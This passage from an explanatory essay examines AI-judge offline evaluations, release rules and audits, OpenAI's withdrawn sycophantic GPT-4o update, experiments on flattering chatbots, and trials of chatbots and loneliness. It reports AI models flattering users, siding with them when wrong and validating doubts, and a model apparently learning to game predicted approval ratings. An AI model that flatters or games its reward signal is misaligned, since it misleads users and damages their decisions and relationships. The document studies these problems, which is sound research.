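To correct the error, people have to mark a sample of replies from both versions, so that the company can measure the judge's accuracy on each. Knowing only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points is not much use, because the true effect in the example could then be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also recommends a small check against trusted labels for every new version, and warns that uncalibrated scores can reverse a ranking completely.

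Two automated measures can give similar results for each version of a system but different estimates of the change between versions. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) compares a cheap classifier with a language model in a live experiment that filtered unwanted content from a recommendation service. For one category, the language model estimated that such content made up 3.6 percent of the total without the filter and 2.9 percent with it. The classifier's estimates were 3.8 and 2.8 percent, both within the margin of error. But the classifier estimated the filter's effect at 1.03 percentage points, nearly 50 percent larger than the language model's 0.70. An error of that size could easily make a change appear to meet a release threshold when it doesn't.

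### How the rule hides its own errors, and how audits find them

Once the company starts using the rule, it stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the rule works. The company runs A/B tests only on changes with offline results between −3.02 and 2.94 points. If it releases a change that gained 4 points offline, it never learns how the change affected resolution.

The relationship is especially likely to break down among large gains, because developers may find ways to raise the judge's score that do nothing for customers. Schultzberg simulated a company with 150 possible changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true offline gains beyond 2 points were associated with worse online results. The company kept releasing about 19 changes per period, of which 31 percent were harmful or useless, three times the permitted rate. A statistical monitor of the remaining A/B tests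 detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of the simulated runs.

Schultzberg's solution is the audit experiment, an A/B test on a random fraction of the changes that the company would otherwise release on their score alone. The test need not delay a release, because most users can have the new version immediately while a small group keeps the old one, as in a short holdout. The choice must be random, since a team that chose for itself might audit only the changes it already doubted. In the example, audited changes should raise resolution by an average of 0.38 points, and a clearly lower figure would show that the rule has stopped working.

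In the simulation, auditing 40 percent of releases detected the breakdown in 96 percent of runs, usually within three or four periods. The company then went back to testing everything. By then it had released 23 bad changes since the breakdown, compared with 59 without audits. A lower audit rate would also detect the breakdown but take longer, which is a serious drawback for a company that releases few changes this way. The company would also need to audit dropped changes to learn how many good ones it is rejecting.

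### What the log of past changes must be like

All these calculations assume the company knows the true averages and variances, but it must estimate them from its log. Schultzberg tested how much this matters by simulating many companies, each with a 5 percent limit on bad releases. On average they stayed well below the limit, but 20 percent of companies with 100 past changes exceeded it, as did 13 percent of those with 200 and 6 percent of those with 400. In the worst case, 17 percent of releases were bad.

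Collecting 200 changes is hard because they must all be of the same kind. Suppose a company pools small edits to the chatbot's instructions with replacements of the underlying model. New models might raise both the score and the resolution rate a lot, while edits hardly affect either. The pooled data would then show a strong relationship even if the score didn't predict the resolution rate within either group. Schultzberg gives an example in which two such groups each have an R² of 0 and the pooled R² is 0.81.

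Pooling can also make a rule look moderately useful when it is dangerous for some changes. In another simulation, the R² was 0.72 for edits, 0.02 for new models and 0.27 for both together. With a 5 percent limit, the pooled rule released about a tenth of the new models without a live test, and 10.6 percent of those were bad. A separate rule for new models would have required an offline gain of 13.5 points and sent every one to a live test. However, few companies will have 200 past changes of a single kind.

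*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people also change their prompts in response to the model they are using, so a fixed set of old prompts and a live test can rank two models differently. The paper gives a condition under which the two rankings must agree, and a company can check this condition approximately from existing data. If the company has no good reason to think the condition holds, it needs a live experiment.

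In the simulations, departing from the bell-curve assumption did little harm when extreme effects were more common than a bell curve predicts, or when the spread of offline effects was lopsided. But when one change in five came from a hidden group with a much weaker link between score and outcome, 26 percent of releases were bad, above the limit of 10 percent. The estimated R² did not reveal the problem, because it was still almost exactly right.

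Two common ways of collecting the data can also make an evaluation look better than it is. If the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, the same chance errors affect both results, and the estimated R² can be 0.98 when the true value is 0.6. If the company has run live tests only on changes that passed an earlier offline check, the log has too narrow a range of scores. Subtracting the noise can then remove more variation than the data contain, and a true R² of 0.6 can be estimated as 1. Schultzberg's correction for this second problem requires knowing exactly what the earlier check was.

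### A test on Upworthy headlines

The only real data in Schultzberg's paper come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article by showing them to random groups of readers. Schultzberg started with 4,873 of these tests, removed those affected by a known fault in the randomisation, and required each headline to have been shown often enough. This left 183 comparisons between two headlines, each from a separate test.

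GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, rather than holding back the point to make them click. After correction for noise, differences in the ratings predicted differences in the online outcome, the share of readers who clicked, with an R² of 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points, more than the largest possible gain of 100, so all 183 headlines would have gone to a live test.

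The score probably predicted clicks poorly because the judge and the readers were responding to different things. A headline that withholds the point may get more clicks because it is less informative. Noise doesn't explain the result, since even without the correction the estimate would have been about two-thirds of the true R². The test shows that the rule does no harm when a score is nearly useless, but because nothing was released, it gives no evidence that the rule makes good releases when a score is useful. It also doesn't show that AI judges can't predict clicks, and Schultzberg suggests trying one that rates how engaging a headline is. Results might also differ between types of headline, but the ten types in the data had only 9 to 27 comparisons each, too few to tell.

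### Comparisons from live products

The most detailed comparison from a working AI product comes from Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers customers asking where their new bank card is. AI judges checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up the delivery data. Nubank ran ten versions of the agent live and compared each with a baseline that could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a human.

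Versions with fewer failures in the offline checks had more satisfied customers. In the two best versions, the failure rate fell by about 20 to 25 points, and a satisfaction score based on whether customers would recommend the service rose by 37 points. A version that barely improved offline barely raised satisfaction. The best results came with a 29-point increase in the share of customers who got help without a human. This matters because, as the researchers note, an agent can also raise its satisfaction score by handing the hardest cases to people.

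Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation reliably predicts results in production and reduces the need for live experiments. Their evidence is a plot of about ten points, without an R². A team deciding whether to release version 9 needs to know if it is better than version 8, but the study compares both with the baseline, which lacked the tools to do the job. A judge could easily detect the difference from that baseline and miss the smaller one between two good versions. Nubank had also used the judges to screen out unpromising versions, so there are no live results for the versions the judges rated lowest.

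Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship doesn't carry over between products. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debts, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For one that explains credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points and satisfaction rose by 4.5. The judges used different criteria for each agent, so a rule fitted to one would give the wrong threshold for another.

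Other companies report good results but use their judges more cautiously. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* that an AI judge's ratings of whether adverts suit a shopper correlate strongly with online business results. The company uses the judge to help choose which systems go on to an A/B test. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) covers short texts that explain why a service recommends a title to watch. The researchers call agreement between judge and humans necessary but not sufficient, so they also ran a five-week test on tens of millions of members. With the explanations, sessions in which people found something to play rose by 0.3 percent. With only one offline result and one online result, the study can't show whether better-rated explanations help more.

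Some firms sell AI judges that predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), by researchers who are developing such a product, explains why high accuracy figures can mean very little. The new page won most of the A/B tests in public collections, so a judge that always picks the new page scores about 75 to 85 percent. The researchers' most promising method gave an inconclusive result on new data.

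### Outcomes outside the rule

This kind of release rule protects only the outcome the company chose when building it. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams there roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments because another measure, such as crashes, session length or retention, got worse. No offline evaluation had flagged these problems. Spotify therefore advises using offline scores to choose what to test, but still running the live test. Spotify sells A/B testing software, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but the rollback figure is a good reason to take it seriously.

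The online outcome in Schultzberg's example is itself a surrogate. After seven days, a customer who gave up after a bad answer may look the same in the logs as one whose problem was solved. Persson and colleagues note that long-term outcomes make it harder to rely on a language model's results, because evaluators must then establish two relationships. Suppose offline scores predict effects after a week with an R² of 0.6, and the effects after a week predict effects after a year with an R² of 0.6. If the scores are related to the one-year effects only through the one-week effects, they predict the one-year effects with an R² of only 0.36. With an R² of 0.3, which is close to that, the company could use the rule to decide just 3 percent of changes without a live experiment. To estimate the R² for one-year effects, the company would need a couple of hundred similar changes that it had already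 followed for a year.

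## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, then began withdrawing it within days. Schultzberg's audits would not have caught this mistake, because an audit is itself an A/B test, and the new version had already done well in one.

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

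### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Besides adding the new reward for thumbs-up clicks, the April update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

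Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks, and that GPT-4o then learned to get high predicted scores too easily. He also cites AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, a woman who asks about a quarrel with her sister may click thumbs-up on an answer that simply takes her side, while a paid rater with no stake in the quarrel may mark it down.

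The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, which the company came to call HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

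A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going, and it praised people in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers put the good test results ahead of the testers' unease and released HH.

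The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. As a joke, one user asked ChatGPT for its opinion on opening a café that served soggy cereal, and it replied that the plan had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

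The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was available for only a few days and probably had little to do with most of them.

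### A bad surrogate, a missing test and an overruled judgement

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about HH before the release, and each had a different blind spot.

| Measure | Result for HH | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Weak maths, coding or general chat | Flattery, which no release test covered |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best versions | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Gradual harm to an ordinary user |
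| Ratings and side-by-side choices | Users preferred it | Answers that displeased the reader | Pleasant answers that gave bad advice |
| Daily returns | Higher | People using ChatGPT less | People returning for flattery instead of help |
| Hands-on testing by staff | "Slightly off" | Odd behaviour that nobody had written a test for | How common or harmful the behaviour was |

The bad surrogate was user approval, which includes ratings, preferences and return visits. Someone who asks for code can test it before rating the answer, but someone who asks whether to leave their job rates the answer months before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A thumbs-up may have become a worse surrogate simply because people were asking different questions, much as progression-free survival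 became a worse surrogate in colorectal cancer once patients had more drugs available. Training on the ratings made the problem worse, because good ratings in the A/B test might then mean only that the model had learned to get good ratings.

OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before release, although its published guidelines already said its models should avoid it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Such a test is also a surrogate, since it measures the chatbot's answers and not the effects on the people who read them. But OpenAI could have used one to detect the problem before release, just as Pfizer might have recognized the danger of torcetrapib from the rise in blood pressure in early trials. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

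OpenAI overruled its testers, who were right about HH, but a single correct warning doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had disliked versions that turned out to be fine. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check and points out that new models often behave a little strangely. If a few uneasy testers could always stop a release, they would also stop some good ones. The testers could have used a sycophancy test to check their impression, and managers would have found the warning harder to dismiss.

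No trial measured HH's effect on the final outcome, as CAST did for the heart drugs. OpenAI withdrew HH after complaints from its most vocal users and a review of early data, and has not published evidence that the average user came to dislike it or was worse off for using it. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The case shows that the approval measures missed a fault OpenAI considered serious enough to withdraw the model, but it is weaker evidence of a sign reversal.

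### Whether a longer A/B test would have helped

A longer test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. Low-quality content on Facebook raised activity at first and lowered it later, and flattery could lose its appeal in the same way, especially once people notice that the chatbot praises everyone. But GG was also too flattering, and it was part of a series of updates that increased ChatGPT use.

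The best evidence comes from a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep, and rated each conversation afterward.

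People consistently rated the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the others, and they felt better after talking to it. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by it, although it remembered nothing between conversations. An A/B test based on ratings would therefore probably have favoured flattery after three weeks as well as after one.

The researchers also asked participants how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent as much time with others, but people in the flattering group had become almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The session ratings and the later measure of social satisfaction had moved in opposite directions, and a team relying on thumbs-up clicks would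 miss this.

The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They found no clear difference in general mood, in how much people felt understood by others, or in intellectual humility (a willingness to admit that one might be wrong). They had also chosen topics where agreement could do harm, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller, but three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect would grow.

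Collecting the same click data for more weeks would probably not have prevented OpenAI's mistake, but surveying users might have. The experiment needed fewer than 1,400 people to detect a small change in social satisfaction. A company with hundreds of millions of users could add a similar survey to its A/B tests at little cost, although users who agree to answer may differ from those who don't.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

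HH was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

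Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. The table compares the endorsed participants' average ratings with those of the others.

| Participants' rating | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
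| Quality of the answers | About 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. Flattering replies reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 percent in one experiment and 21 percent in the other. Of the participants who wrote letters to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

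One of these experiments also varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This matters for hands-on testing like OpenAI's, where some testers worried mainly about tone. A company could end the complaints by toning down the gushing language, while the chatbot went on telling people they had done nothing wrong.

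These experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading an answer, and some may have apologised later anyway. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a few participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison chatbot was critical, not neutral, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this last problem by including a neutral chatbot and still found higher ratings for flattery.

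### Thumbs-up ratings in conversations with Claude

Participants in an experiment may rate a chatbot differently from people who use one by choice. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed how people rate its own chatbot, Claude. The paper examined how often conversations could leave people "disempowered", meaning that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

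A transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have such effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is watching them, declare that a partner is "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of disempowerment potential. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

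The main sample contained about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Software conversations are far more common, so an average rating across all conversations mostly reflects the subjects with the lowest risk.

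To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up. For each of the three types of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential, and this pattern was consistent across subjects.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that was not theirs. Some had sent a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but may miss cases such as a user coming to believe in a conspiracy, because that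 user has no reason to complain.

These results do not show that the conversations harmed people. In the main sample, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. The ratings come only from users who chose to click, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and users who want a chatbot to settle an argument might rate any reply highly.

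Timing could also explain part of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall. Since no month's rate exceeded 83.7 percent, timing could put their rate at most about 4 percentage points above the overall average.

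Anthropic uses more than raw clicks to train Claude, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Theirs had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts with Claude's help, such as one in which a tired user asks it to "just decide for me", and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers did not substantially change the share that encouraged disempowerment. This is better than raw approval ratings would suggest, but selecting for preferred answers still did not remove the problem. Because the prompts were artificial and the automated grading was inconsistent, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

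### What OpenAI changed afterward

In its first statement about HH, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This change may not be enough, because participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering chatbot throughout the three weeks. Satisfaction measured after a month or a year could still be a poor surrogate for whether the advice helped people.

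A few days later, OpenAI announced more specific changes. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even small updates. These commitments address the missing test and the overruled judgement. They do less to fix the bad surrogate, because OpenAI promised better A/B experiments but didn't name any new outcome to measure.

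In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. By the autumn, OpenAI was letting customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and was also aiming for more daily users.

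Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 participants such a choice. The participants talked briefly to the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without being told which was which, then said which one they would most like to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent. They were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot had given the most useful advice.

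## Randomised trials of chatbots and loneliness

A lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot may feel better that evening but be just as lonely a month later, or lonelier if the chatbot has replaced friends. Researchers have measured loneliness in chatbot users over periods from 15 minutes to a year, so it is one of the few outcomes for which early results can be compared with later ones.

### Relief after a single session

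*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned online workers to a 15-minute activity. Some talked to a companion chatbot built on GPT-3 and instructed to be creative, interesting and talkative. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after the activity.

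| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with a human stranger, so De Freitas and colleagues judged the two comparable. But the groups were small, and the published test statistics imply that the stranger could have reduced loneliness by about 7 points more than the chatbot or 6 points less. The researchers also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when they included them.

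A second experiment used a GPT-4 chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In one group, 314 people completed a 15-minute chat on each of seven days. In the other, 362 people only reported how lonely they felt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes the benefit in both experiments as temporary relief, driven by "feeling heard". It also reports that the companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or a chatbot that only helped with tasks did. A marketing professor quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review calls the work causal evidence of "momentary relief".

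Momentary relief is a real benefit, and for someone alone at midnight it may be the only one available. But these experiments could not detect one of the main suspected harms, which is that chatbots replace conversations with friends. In the single-session study, the researchers told participants not to socialise with anyone else during the 15 minutes, which made the comparison cleaner but left no human contact for the chatbot to replace.

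### Trials lasting two weeks to a month

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, her student Ruo-Ning Li and their colleagues tested whether the relief builds up over time in 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked to a supportive chatbot, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent in the group that texted a student and by about 2 percent in each of the other two.

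The comparison between the chatbot and journaling is more informative. In the short experiments, a companion chatbot did better than journaling, but in the longer study, a chatbot used daily for two weeks did no better than writing a single sentence. The studies used different chatbots and different people, so duration may not be the only reason for the difference. It is also unclear whether the students' chatbot remembered previous conversations, and if it didn't, it might have been a poor companion.

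The comparison between the chatbot and a person is not entirely fair, because the paired students had met briefly before they started texting and could become friends. Lila Metko, writing in the newsletter BrainPost, reports that more than twice as many students kept talking to their human partner after the study as to the chatbot. She also notes that negative mood fell in both groups that exchanged messages. A company that tracked its users' mood would therefore have counted this chatbot as a success.

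Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for 21 days. They found that a companion chatbot had no significant effect, good or bad, on social health or relationships, though a trial of that size would miss a small effect.

Some evidence suggests instead that the benefit can last. The best comes from a study described in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, which compared two groups with similar loneliness at the start. The group that used Replika, a popular companion app, was less lonely after one, three and five months. The other group had access to counselling and health education. For older people, the evidence is too limited to use. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants,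 and its confidence interval ranges from a very large reduction in loneliness to a very large increase.

In the largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

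In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the groups may not have had very different experiences.

OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that voice users were less lonely than text users, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose how long to use it after the trial had begun, so adjusting for usage time partly undoes the randomisation. Suppose only very lonely people would type to a chatbot for an hour, while all sorts of people would talk to one for that long. Comparing the long users in each group would then make voice seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

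The finding that attracted most attention was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but this finding has a similar weakness, because something else could have caused both. For example, someone whose flatmate moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier and have more time to use ChatGPT. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the flatmate had not yet left. Pandora's records of past listening were misleading in a similar way. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, such as by limiting some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

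Across all nine groups, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. If ChatGPT caused both changes, the loss of human contact might matter more later on than the relief from loneliness. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot, the time of year or the repeated questions caused the changes.

### Surveys over a year

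No randomised trial has lasted long enough to show how chatbots affect loneliness over a year. Two surveys have lasted that long. The more useful one, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), examined whether social chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted social chatbot use. It followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the survey's four rounds, and 979 answered all of them. In each round, between 26 and 30 percent had used a chatbot socially, such as for company or advice about their lives.

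In one survey, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This is what one would expect if lonely people turned to chatbots and the chatbots made them lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection.

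Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a stable view of oneself, which a technology is unlikely to change in a few months. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Knowing which change came first also doesn't show that it caused the other. Someone sliding into depression might start confiding in a chatbot in spring and stop seeing friends by summer, but would have stopped seeing them even without the chatbot.

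*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still deeply engaged with their chatbots had slightly lower well-being, and this difference was associated with spending less time with people in person. The researchers suggest that chatbots displaced human company. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same second survey, so causation could equally run in the other direction. Engagement in the first survey had no direct link to well-being in the second.

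### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for fourteen days and 319 for one day. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. Participants answered five surveys and gave short daily reports during the experiment, then completed another survey two weeks after it ended.

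The one-day break for the comparison group was deliberate. If that group had given up nothing, its members would have known at once that they were the comparison group, and people told to quit might have been more likely to leave the study. With a one-day break, everyone had agreed to quit and did so at least briefly. The experiment therefore measures the effect of thirteen further days without AI.

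The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A reduction of 0.10 would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterward | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
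| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap widened day by day |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. Based on the p-values, the true reduction in loneliness could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 during the break, and from about 0.03 to 0.30 afterward. These ranges overlap too much for the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 to be evidence that the benefit grew. The trial found no clear effect on mood or general well-being at either time.

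The result is surprising because these people used AI so little for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of them, and only about 3 percent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had replaced small exchanges that happen to be sociable, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written comments, 8 percent of those on the longer break mentioned asking people things they would otherwise have asked AI. But 42 percent said their social lives had changed little or not at all, so a minority may account for most of the average effect.

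In the trial, the heaviest users did not gain noticeably more from stopping than lighter users, as they should have if time spent with a chatbot made people lonely. People who had held an account for longer did gain noticeably more than newer users, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. But sign-up dates were not randomised, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

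Uneven dropout is a reason for caution about the trial's results. By the end of the two weeks, 26 percent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the fourteen-day group, possibly because the bonus for completing the break was only $5.71 for one day but $80 for fourteen. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and sociable, losing them would make the longer break look better than it was. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data for dropout, but reweighting can only correct for recorded differences.

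Of those who finished the longer break, 19 percent had used AI during it, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The later result is also hard to interpret. People in the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less than the others, but usage data from those who agreed to share it showed no clear difference. The lasting benefit might come from the break itself, from a continuing reduction in use, or from people's belief that they had changed.

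### Why researchers take the product away

Paying existing users to give up every AI assistant at once avoids the problems of two other trial designs, and economists have already used this approach to study Facebook. The first alternative is to give ChatGPT to half of a group of people who have never used it. Such people are increasingly scarce, and those who remain may differ from everyone else in age, work or attitude. Results from their first month with a chatbot might also not generalise to people who have relied on one for three years. The second is for a company to withhold ChatGPT from some of its own users, but they can switch to a competing chatbot.

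One limit of deactivation studies is that people who depend on AI too much to give it up for the $40 a week offered won't take part. They may include the people it has isolated most and those it helps most.

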